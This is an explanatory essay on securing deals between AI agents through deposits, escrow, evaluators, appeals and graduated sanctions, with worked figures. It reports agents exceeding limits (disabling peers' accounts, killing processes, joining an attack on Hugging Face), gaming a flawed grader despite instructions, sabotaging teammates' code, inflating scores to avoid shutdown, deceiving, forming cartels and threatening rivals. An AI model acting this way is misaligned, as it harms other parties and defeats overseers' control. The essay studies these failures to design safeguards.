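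The cost of tying up money also limits how far a buyer should replace checks with larger deposits. Each check of an honest report costs the two sides a total of 17.5, of which 10 is for the check and 7.5 is for good reports that it rejects. If tying up a deposit costs 1% of its value per job, the cheapest combination is to check about 21% of jobs and ask for a deposit of about 270. If it costs 0.1%, the buyer should check about 7% of jobs and ask for about 1,080.

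A larger stake makes cheating less attractive, but it also makes it more expensive to operate honestly and can change how much effort an honest agent puts in. Gatta and colleagues include this cost to honest agents in their model of agents that can abandon a bad record.

A seller that fails the check forfeits its deposit, whether it lied or made a mistake. Some penalty for mistakes gives sellers a reason to take care, but a buyer that wants to spare honest sellers can require a second, independent check before a seller forfeits its deposit. The deposit then has to rise from 300 to about 370, because more fabrications escape the penalty, but an honest seller's average loss falls from 4 per job to about 0.2. If 3% of honest reports contain a real error that every check finds, the loss falls only to about 3.

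### Who decides that the seller failed

Escrow and deposits reduce the need to trust the other party by shifting trust to whoever judges the work. In ACP, an agent-commerce protocol from the company Virtuals Protocol, a third agent, the evaluator, assesses a delivery before the escrow pays out. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) warns that a compromised evaluator can routinely approve fraudulent work or reject sound work.

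The survey suggests remedies including randomly chosen committees, monitoring for unusual approval patterns, and deposits that evaluators forfeit for misconduct. But an evaluator's deposit has to be large, and somebody has to judge the evaluator. A seller that has fabricated a report and stands to lose 400 would pay the evaluator almost that much for a favourable ruling. If others expose one corrupt ruling in ten, the evaluator's deposit must be about 4,000 to deter it from accepting.

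ERC-8183, proposed as an Ethereum standard in February 2026, follows the same pattern as ACP. A client funds a task, a provider submits the work, and an evaluator decides whether to pay the provider or refund the client. *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (2026) tested cases in which the evaluator approved a wrong answer, rejected a right one or did nothing. It compared ordinary evaluators with programs that recompute the answer before releasing any money.

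In the basic version of ERC-8183, the evaluator can still approve the work after the deadline if nobody has claimed the refund, so a client that delays claiming it may end up paying. The self-checking versions require a ruling before the deadline.

The tasks in that study were to calculate digital fingerprints of documents, which a program can verify exactly. A market study is harder to verify, but some of its claims can be tested exactly. A contract could make the seller forfeit its deposit if any certificate in the market study is missing from the official register on the delivery date. Under PACT, the agreed test overrides the written description of the job if the two conflict. This makes rulings more predictable, but the deposit secures only what the test covers, so a market study could pass and still omit the most important supplier.

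For work that needs judgement, PACT allows a jury whose members lose money if they vote for the losing side. That gives jurors a reason to vote for the answer they expect from the others. The scheme can therefore reward an agreed lie as well as the truth, as can paying witnesses for matching reports.

When several agents work in a chain, the ruling also has to identify which one failed. In SYLVA, each agent signs a receipt that records a fingerprint of the input it received. If the customer rejects the result, at least three other agents redo the disputed steps from those inputs. Only an agent whose output they can't reproduce loses its stake.

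Zhao simulated a market of 64 agents that processed invoices in four steps. When the market blamed the whole chain for each failure, it wrongly penalised accurate specialists 21.7% of the time and completed only 13.7% of jobs. When it blamed only the faulty step, it wrongly penalised them 2.0% of the time and completed 83.4% of jobs. The comparison is good evidence against collective punishment, but much weaker evidence of how accurately agents can assign blame, because Zhao set the false-alarm rate at 2% in advance and the simulated replays had access to the expected answers.

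### Who should receive the forfeited money

If the buyer receives the deposit, it has a reason to complain falsely. In the report job with a deposit of 300, an honest buyer gains 50, while a buyer that keeps a sound report, gets a false complaint upheld and collects the deposit gains 450.

Even an honest buyer would check too often if it received the forfeited deposit. Checking a sound report normally costs the buyer 12.5, but one sound report in twenty fails the check, and receiving 300 each time would turn that cost into an average gain of 2.5. The buyer would therefore check every delivery, and an honest seller's average loss would rise from 4 to 20 per job.

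Sending the money elsewhere removes this temptation but brings back the buyer's temptation to stop checking honest sellers. As a compromise, Sharma proposes that a successful challenger recover its costs and receive a bounty limited to a small fraction of the bond, with the rest going to neither party. With the report job's figures, a bounty of 15 plus costs of 10 is far too small to make checking honest sellers worthwhile, so the buyer would still need a binding commitment to check at random.

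PACT also requires every challenger to put up a stake, which it loses if the challenge fails. Suppose an arbiter wrongly upholds 20% of false complaints. A stake of 25 is enough to deter a buyer that would gain only a refund of 100. If the buyer would also collect the deposit of 300, the stake has to be 100. The stake can also discourage honest complaints, especially from buyers that doubt the arbiter.

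PACT also favours paying the seller on delivery and recovering the money if a challenge succeeds. This rule would require a larger seller's bond, because only money the seller hasn't spent can be recovered. In the report job, the bond has to be 400 instead of 300 to deter a seller that moves the payment at once.

*AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing an economy of agents, sends forfeited stakes to a common treasury, so the buyer gains nothing from a false complaint. But the branch that rules on disputes also controls the treasury, and it would be better if judges could not benefit from the stakes they order forfeited.

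### Damage much larger than the deposit

A false report that cost 100 can lead a buyer into a contract on which it loses 50,000. A deposit of 300 still deters the seller, because deterrence depends on what the seller gains by cheating, not on what the buyer loses. But the deposit covers almost none of the buyer's loss.

Deterrence also fails if someone else benefits from the lie. If a supplier secretly pays the seller's agent 1,000 to list a false certificate, the gain from cheating rises to 1,060 and the necessary deposit to almost 7,000. The buyer usually won't know about the payment, so it should ask for a larger deposit when outsiders have a lot to gain from the contents of a report.

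The problem is most severe when an agent handles its customer's money, since it can gain everything it holds. In the model by Gatta and colleagues, if the agent faces no other penalty and ignores future business, cheating pays unless the stake, as a share of the money entrusted, is at least

(share it could take − fee rate) / (1 − cost of tying up the stake).

An agent that could take all of a customer's money, charges a 5% fee and pays 1% to tie up its stake would need a stake equal to 96% of the customer's money. Few honest agents could afford that, which is the main argument for bringing in an insurer.

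### The Agentic Risk Standard

Hua and colleagues propose the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for holding and paying out money when agents do jobs for customers. The researchers come from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and companies that work on agent payments.

The standard relies on escrow for jobs that put only the fee at risk, such as writing a report. Both sides sign an agreement that states the task, the deadline and how to judge success. The customer locks the fee, the agent delivers, and an evaluator decides whether the agent receives the fee or the customer gets it back. Escrow alone would leave the report job with the 80% checking rate.

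When an agent needs the customer's money before anyone can judge the result, the standard adds an underwriter, who takes on the risk of loss for a premium. The underwriter may require the agent to post collateral. If the agent refuses, the customer can go ahead without cover or cancel.

In the paper's example, a customer, Andy, wants to convert $10 into Canadian dollars. The agent charges $2, the underwriter charges $0.20 and asks the agent for $1 in collateral, and a bank receipt serves as evidence. If the policy covers a failure, the agent can forfeit the $1 and the underwriter reimburses Andy up to an agreed limit. An agent that kept the $10 would still be $9 ahead even after losing the collateral, compared with a $2 fee for doing the job, so the collateral is too small to deter theft by itself.

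*RAILS* (2026) compares standards of this type to securities clearing houses, which have for decades used margin and collateral to limit losses. Clearing houses have an easier task in one respect, because it is usually clear whether a trader has paid.

### What the simulation tested

Hua and colleagues tested the version with an underwriter on 5,000 simulated jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. The underwriter asks for collateral that rises with the estimated risk, slowly at first and then steeply. In one of their settings, it asks for $18 of collateral on $100 of a customer's money when the estimated risk is 5%, and $88 when it is 40%. The fair premium, which just covers the underwriter's expected loss after collateral, is between $4 and $5 in both cases.

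With accurate risk estimates and no surcharge on the fair premium, customers bought cover for 45% of jobs and their average loss fell by 61%, but the underwriter ended 1,412 in debt. A 10% surcharge left it with a surplus of 3,419. Doubling the premium cut the share of covered jobs to 13% and the reduction in losses to 24%. These loss figures exclude the premiums customers paid.

Mistaken estimates were far more damaging. When the underwriter missed every risk, it charged so little that customers bought cover for 82% of jobs, and it ended 67,483 in debt. A real underwriter in that position would have stopped paying claims, so customers would have been less protected than they seemed in the simulation.

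Failures also fell by 12–23% across the range of surcharges, because risky jobs did not go ahead. Each agent had a fixed chance of failing, whatever it had at stake, so the simulation could not show deterrence. It also assumed that everyone learned the true outcome of each job, which rules out false alarms.

The simulation therefore supports the standard as insurance but does not test its effect on dishonest agents. Hua and colleagues did not calibrate the simulation to real markets, and they regard estimating risk as the main obstacle. In *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026), one of the researchers, Chandler Fang, calls the paper a first step and says that later work should show how to assess risk in different uses.

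### Sellers with no money of their own

Deposits favour sellers with capital, who may be no more honest than sellers without it. An operator that takes ten report jobs at once needs 3,000 for deposits before it has earned anything. It could begin with jobs a tenth of the size, which need deposits of 30 each. A surety could also post the money for a fee, but it would have to judge an operator with no record.

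An established seller needs a smaller deposit because failing a check would also lose it expected future business, which deters cheating as much as a deposit of the same value. In the report job with 20% checking, a seller that would lose 200 in expected future business needs a deposit of 100 instead of 300. This is sensible for the buyer but gives established sellers another advantage over newcomers.

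Some designs also require a deposit to join the market. AgentCity's default is 1,000 units, which each agent gets back when it leaves with no work pending. The deposit limits how many names one party can afford to hold at once. It does less to prevent whitewashing, since a cheat that hasn't forfeited its deposit can leave, collect the money and register again under a new name.

An agent may own nothing. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that agents can't be sued and face no real consequence for breaking a contract except being shut down. It proposes having a blockchain program hold the payment and release it when the agent submits a cryptographic proof of completion. This works for a calculation, but no such proof can establish that a market study is accurate. The paper also overlooks that a customer can often sue the agent's operator if it knows who that is.

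A deposit deters dishonesty only if the loss falls on someone who can change the agent's behaviour, such as an operator that puts up its own money. If the agent pledges money that another customer entrusted to it, that customer would pay for a lie it knew nothing about, so buyers should ask whose money secures the job. If an agent controls its own funds, its deposit can still compensate a victim, but it deters only if the agent responds to losses. The simulated merchants that kept fabricating after losing sales suggest that some agents would not.

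### What exists and what is only proposed

Agents can already pay each other automatically through x402, a protocol launched in May 2025 that lets software pay for data and services over the web. It transfers money but does not hold it back while someone judges the work. Deposits for honest work are less developed, and Xiong and colleagues found no working version of ERC-8004's registry for independent checks.

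| Scheme | Who decides | What happens to the money after a failure | Status in the sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-8183 | An evaluator | The payment returns to the client | Proposed standard with working reference code |
| Agentic Risk Standard | An evaluator or arbiter | The fee returns to the customer; collateral offsets the underwriter's payout | Open-source specification, tested in simulation |
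| PACT | An agreed test or a jury | The challenger gets its costs and a small bounty; neither party gets the rest | Draft of July 2026 by one author |
| SYLVA | At least three agents that redo the work | The stake goes to the customer | Simulations, trials with a live model and 19 transactions on a test network |
| AgentCity | A verification program and a disputes branch | The stake goes to a common treasury | Proposal |

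SYLVA comes closest to a test of deposits with working software. Its penalties, 8 to 25 times the fee for a step, are large enough that rare checks suffice. With the report job's check, a deposit of 8 times the price would deter a seller from cheating if the buyer checked about 9% of jobs, and a deposit of 25 times the price would require checking only about 3%. Both percentages depend on the false-alarm rate staying at 5%. Before setting deposits this way, a market should run its checks on work it knows to be honest, without taking anyone's money, and count how many sellers would have forfeited their deposits.

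## What to do about a peer found dishonest

Refusing payment or taking the seller's deposit settles only one deal. The buyer's agent still has to decide how to treat the seller afterwards and whether to tell anyone else. The agent could be wrong about the seller, so its response should depend on how good the evidence is and how much of the harm from a mistake it could repair.

### Seven responses, from mild to severe

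| Response | Evidence it needs | Can the buyer undo it? | Who suffers if the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | Any doubt | Yes | Hardly anyone; the seller spends time answering |
| Check more | A chance of fabrication high enough to make a check worth its cost | Yes, at once | The buyer pays for checks, and the seller loses some payments to false alarms |
| Offer smaller jobs | A failed check without a convincing explanation | Yes | The seller loses income |
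| Require security | The same, plus a check reliable enough to decide who forfeits | Yes, until the seller forfeits it | Sellers with little capital |
| Stop dealing | A chance of fabrication so high that even checked work loses money | Yes, but the buyer may never learn that it should | The seller, and a buyer that loses a good supplier |
| Warn others | Strong evidence that others can examine | Only in part, because lost orders don't come back | The seller, its other customers, and the accuser's own credibility |
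| Report to an operator or authority | Documents; more of them if the recipient can impose penalties | The buyer can withdraw a report, but not always its effects | The operator and everyone who relies on the agent |

Asking the peer for an explanation takes little effort and can distinguish an error from a lie. But it also gives a liar time to prepare a story, so the buyer should save its own copy of the evidence first.

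Smaller jobs limit what the buyer can lose, but they reveal little about the seller. A job a tenth the size of the report job would have a price of 10, the same as the cost of a check, so the buyer would check it only to learn about the seller. But a cheat willing to wait for a larger job would do the small ones honestly.

A buyer that stops all dealings with a seller it judged dishonest gets no more evidence that could correct a mistaken judgment. If it keeps ordering and checks more closely, an honest seller's deliveries will mostly pass and the suspicion will fade. A buyer that has stopped ordering can still test its judgment some months later by offering the seller a small job and checking all of it.

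A team that excludes an agent also loses that agent's work. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) tested defences for teams in which an attacker had corrupted some of the agents. Teams completed 83% of tasks under methods that isolated the suspects, and 97% under one that corrected the suspects' internal activations and kept them working. A buyer can't correct the activations of another party's model, but the model's operator can, which is a reason to report a dishonest agent to its operator early.

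The order of the seven responses is not strict. A private message to the seller's operator may do less harm than dropping the seller, and it may be the only way to get an agent repaired after an attacker has taken it over. But if the operator ordered the lie, the message only alerts the operator, and the buyer has to go to the marketplace or an authority instead.

### What one failed check justifies

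In the report job, whose figures are invented, a report that fails one check has a 64% chance of being fabricated. If one seller in ten always fabricates and the others never do, the seller's next report has the same chance of being fabricated. A buyer loses money by ordering once that chance passes 56%, so one failed check seems to be a reason to drop the seller at once.

But a second, independent check of the same report costs only 10. If the report fails again, the chance that the seller is a cheat rises to 97%, and the buyer should stop ordering. If it passes, the chance falls to 27%, and the buyer can keep ordering as long as it checks every delivery.

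A public warning needs stronger evidence because it takes work away from the seller everywhere, while other buyers could often protect themselves at little cost. Suppose a warning stops a buyer from placing ten orders, and that buyer would otherwise have checked each delivery and left after the first failure. A cheat would have cost the buyer 37.5 on average before being caught. An honest seller would have received about eight of the ten orders, worth about 580 to the buyer and seller together. The warning therefore does more good than harm only if the seller is more than about 94% likely to be a cheat.

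One failed check falls far short of the 94% threshold, and two independent failed checks just reach it. Two failed checks don't reach it if the models that ran them share many of their errors, or if both checks found a real but innocent mistake.

The 94% threshold depends on other buyers checking. If they never checked, a cheat would take 1,000 from each of them over ten orders, and the warning would be worthwhile above 47%. Even then, the buyer could publish the result of its check without calling the seller a liar. That would prompt the others to check, which would give them most of the protection of a warning at much less risk to an honest seller.

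### Forgiving a failure

A buyer that drops every seller after one failed check will eventually lose all its honest ones. Suppose the buyer pays in advance, checks every delivery, and has a 90% chance of needing the same seller again. It can then ignore up to about three in four failed checks, chosen at random, without making fabrication pay better than honest work. False alarms would end the relationship with an honest seller about once in 80 jobs instead of once in 20, but a seller that always fabricates would deliver an average of 3.6 reports instead of 1.2.

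An agent should choose at random which failures to forgive. If it always forgave the first, a cheat could fabricate without penalty until its first failure.

Forgiveness matters more when both sides can retaliate. In Axelrod's computer tournaments, a strategy called tit for tat did very well by cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Suppose two agents that sell to each other both follow this strategy, and one wrongly concludes that a delivery was bad. It cheats in return, the other cheats back in the next round, and they keep taking turns cheating until another error breaks the cycle. If each agent instead ignores a third of the failures it sees, one mistake leads to only two acts of retaliation on average.

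Retaliation can also make honest agents dishonest. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which three copies of the same Claude model worked on one server. Each was told to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew about the others at first. The copies of every model tested soon assumed, wrongly, that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed the others' processes, and resorted to deception by disguising their own code as a rival's.

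Some runs ended in a truce, in which agents apologised, removed their harmful code, explained the conflicting orders and asked for a human to step in. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended this way, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Even the Mythos models sometimes locked other agents out first and restored their access later. Copies of one model may also make peace more easily than agents from different developers.

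### One hundred agents and a flaw in the grading

Agents can have good evidence of cheating and still lack any useful way to respond. In September 2026, Google DeepMind published Paglieri and colleagues' case study of 100 agents working on 71 mathematical problems. All the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Clark in *Import AI 472*. They had instructions not to cheat and a warning that the system would detect cheating and give no credit for it. They could post on a public board, message each other privately, and read a library of every solution the system had accepted.

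The agents genuinely solved 37 problems in the first 57 minutes. One agent then found a flaw in the automatic grading. Others learned to exploit it from the library and messages, and within 27 minutes the group had claimed credit for the remaining 34 problems.

| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite the rule |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated at first, then used it |
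| Objectors | 24% | Refused to use it and protested |
| Unaware | 62% | Never noticed |

Of the 38 agents that noticed the cheating, 24 objected. They found it by examining the accepted solutions. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes one agent that audited the library and told three puzzled peers that they couldn't follow the mathematics because there was none. Another built a test that any other agent could have repeated, confirmed that the flaw worked, and declined to exploit it.

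The objectors warned peers privately, posted on the public board and filed bug reports, some with proposed fixes. At least one stopped work in protest, and others demanded that the organisers cancel the cheats' credit and reopen the problems. Some of the converts also reported the flaw and suggested fixes, so an agent that reports cheating may be cheating itself.

None of this stopped the cheating. The complaints went to a channel that nobody monitored during the run. The agents had no way to dispute a solution, remove it from the library or penalise the agent that submitted it. A boycott put no pressure on the cheats, since they needed nothing from the agents that stopped work. Each problem also closed permanently once the system accepted a solution, so even a prompt reply from the organisers might have come too late for many problems.

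The same rule helps explain why some reluctant agents gave in. While they worked on a genuine proof, a cheat could take the problem with a fraction of the effort. The warning in their instructions also had little effect once they saw false solutions enter the library without consequences, and one agent concluded that the warning "now appears to be a bluff".

Paglieri and colleagues call for graduated sanctions and a way to resolve disputes. The Next Web explains that they draw on Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities govern shared resources, and treat the library as one. They also argue that repairing the grader would not be enough, because cheats can look for the next flaw faster than organisers can close it. Cutting off communication would not have been a good remedy either, because the library that spread the method was also where the objectors found the proof.

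The four shares come from a single run, and the 100 agents were copies of one model, so their choices were not independent. Anthropic found that copies of a model often make identical choices. In one case, 18 of 30 agents picked the same name for a piece of work. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in other runs, so it was probably not due to chance, but copies of another model could divide very differently. At least one objector also guessed that its honesty was being tested, and the objectors had a selfish reason to complain, since the cheats were taking their problems.

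METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that some 1,200 OpenAI agents found an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. But Anderson wrote in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that, as of late August, he knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the others. He points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that found it were a less honest group to begin with than DeepMind's agents.

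### Teams with one disloyal member

The DeepMind agents worked in parallel, so an honest one could keep working despite the cheats until the problems ran out. A disloyal agent does more damage in a team whose members depend on each other. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, tested this with four agents that had three minutes to prepare and serve soups in a video game. They ran 720 games, all with GPT-5.4 mini agents. In some games one agent announced one action and did another, in some it took over its teammates' jobs, and in some it moved half-finished food to inconvenient places. Nothing the others said could change its behaviour, so the team could recover only by working around it.

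The other agents named the culprit in 88–97% of cases, but naming it did not help much by itself. Recovery was clearest when the same message also described the problem, for example that a pot contained only tomatoes, so that a teammate could fix it. 61% of teams managed this against the agent that broke its word, but only 31% did against the agent that moved food, which did the most damage. Better messages may not have caused the recovery, since some problems may be easier both to describe and to fix.

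Heo and colleagues also gave some teams a stronger instruction to identify who was causing a breakdown. The instruction helped against the most damaging agent, but it reduced output by 37.5% in games where everyone was loyal. After a failure, some of Chen's models re-checked the culprit and others re-checked the whole team. Heo's result favours concentrating on the culprit, because a general instruction to be suspicious does the most harm when no one is dishonest.

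A smaller experiment, *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?*, gave six agents a scientific study to carry out together. In six of its eleven runs, one agent had secret instructions that described five ways of distorting the results as if they were scientific standards. The other agents always responded first by objecting. In one run, the coordinator repeated its demand six times, then the team left out the saboteur's part and submitted an incomplete study. In another, the coordinator and the saboteur each wrote a program to overwrite the other's work, and both kept improving their programs.

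The saboteur did best when it held a position of trust. In the run where it was the auditor, it changed its teammates' code at least six times, and the final results were its false ones. In another run, it got past the auditor by documenting its distortion openly. The auditor checked that the records were consistent and approved them without asking whether the calculation made sense.

Six runs with one model can't show how often any of this happens. The saboteur also believed that it was defending proper methods, so it wasn't lying in the usual sense. The experimenter had tricked it into this belief because the model had refused direct orders to commit fraud. No penalty would have deterred such an agent, and the others could protect the study only by keeping the saboteur's work out.

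### Authority that grows and shrinks with trust

The agents in these tests had to invent their responses during the conflict. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes deciding on responses in advance. Under its "graduated authority", an agent that has earned little trust faces a cap on the value of its transactions and compulsory oversight, while one with a strong reputation works with little supervision.

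Reputation counts for less when the stakes are high. In areas such as healthcare, even a trusted agent would have access only while it performs a single task, with human approval where appropriate. An agent that delegates part of a job could grant only the permissions that part requires, so that one dishonest subcontractor could not endanger the whole job.

The response to a failure depends mainly on whether the damage is reversible. If another agent can redo a failed step, the system reassigns it automatically. If the step is critical and irreversible, such as a financial trade, the system stops the work at once or calls a human. "Circuit breakers" also cancel access for an agent and those working under it if the agent's reputation drops suddenly or a monitor flags suspicious behaviour.

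A rival could use false complaints to trigger a circuit breaker against an honest agent. In the report job, five false complaints were enough to lower an honest seller's score from 0.91 to 0.74, and a sudden drop triggers the cut-off. Tomašev and colleagues list such sabotage among the threats to their design, along with groups of agents that conspire to blacklist a competitor. They suggest damping changes in reputation, but this also gives a real cheat more time. It would be safer to let the breaker only suspend an agent until someone has reviewed the complaints, because a wrongly suspended agent loses some days of work, whereas expulsion could end its business.

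Incentives are another reason to start with mild penalties. If the smallest offence led to expulsion, a seller that had committed one would lose nothing more by committing a large fraud. Mild penalties may also lead to more honest reports, since models inflated other models' scores when a low score meant shutdown.

A graduated scale punishes a first offence lightly, so a cheat may commit one large fraud and leave before it reaches the severe penalties. The cap on transactions partly addresses this by keeping a newcomer's first fraud small, but a patient cheat can work its way up to a higher cap. *Intelligent AI Delegation* is a design rather than a working system, so no one has yet measured how well the cap and the penalties work together.

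### Appeals

An appeal lets an agent contest a penalty before someone other than its accuser. In a similar design by Tomašev and colleagues, a job counts as successful unless the customer challenges it within a set period and posts a bond equal to the agent's. If automatic rules can't settle the matter, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. A mistake found after that period still counts against the agent's reputation. The same panel could hear appeals against a bad entry or a suspension.

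Allowing appeals need not weaken deterrence. Suppose that a review in the report job would clear nine in ten wrongly accused sellers but also one in ten guilty ones, and that a seller pays a fee to appeal and gets it back if it wins. With the payment of 100 at stake and a fee just above 11, a guilty seller loses money on average by appealing, while an honest one still gains about 89. If only honest sellers appeal, the review reverses nine in ten false penalties, and the buyer can deter fabrication by checking 76% of jobs instead of 80%.

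These figures leave out the cost of the review and hold only if sellers know whether they are guilty. A seller that believes its own mistaken report will appeal, lose, and pay the fee as well. The reviewer also needs to use different evidence than the first judge did, or at least a different kind of model.

### Whether agents should police each other

Giving agents any role in enforcement creates a risk that they will punish peers that have done nothing wrong, as the Claude agents with conflicting orders did. Another test by Anthropic suggests that an agent with information its peers lack is also at risk. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one member. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models only 17–36%. A single agent given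 all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Some of the decisive facts probably never came up in the groups, but if agents also penalised peers for contradicting the group, an agent that was right would have even less reason to speak.

Agents with the power to punish could also collude to use it for their own benefit. In Anthropic's pricing games, three to eight competing sellers with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices through the public listings. Sellers that can fix prices could presumably agree to complain about a cheaper rival.

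An agent may also exceed its authority while trying to enforce a rule. During the conflict on the shared server, one agent running Mythos Preview considered revoking its peers' access. It described this as "potentially harmful to real colleagues" and weighed it against leaving the server unusable. Being able to lock them out did not give it the authority to do so, and an agent in a dispute is badly placed to judge whether its case is an exception.

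The usual reply is that agents should only report dishonesty, and that humans or rules agreed in advance should decide what to do about it. This answers much of the objection, because a false report that someone investigates does less damage than a false punishment, and a human can check whether several accusers have the same owner. Agents can also still protect themselves, since a buyer can check more or switch sellers without anyone's permission.

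Reporting a dishonest peer works only if someone reads the report in time. DeepMind's objectors did report, but the run was over by the time anyone looked. Too many reports can also be a problem. Tomašev and colleagues warn that overseers who get frequent, often false alarms start approving things by habit. If buyers in the report job referred a report to a human only after it failed two independent checks, the human would receive about half as many cases and very few false ones, but more fabrications would go unreported.

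Rules agreed in advance can apply until a human responds, as long as they trigger only reversible steps. In DeepMind's system, a formal dispute could have kept a problem open until a review, so a cheat would have gained nothing by being first. Requiring challengers to put up a small stake, as in PACT, would discourage agents from using disputes to delay honest rivals.

Training agents to stand up to dishonest peers is a less certain remedy. Anderson describes a tension between making agents resist bad influences and keeping them from starting needless conflicts. He reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to that training combined with some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left out both. For now, it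 is probably safer to put the power to punish into a market's rules, where people can inspect and change it, than to train agents to punish on their own judgement.
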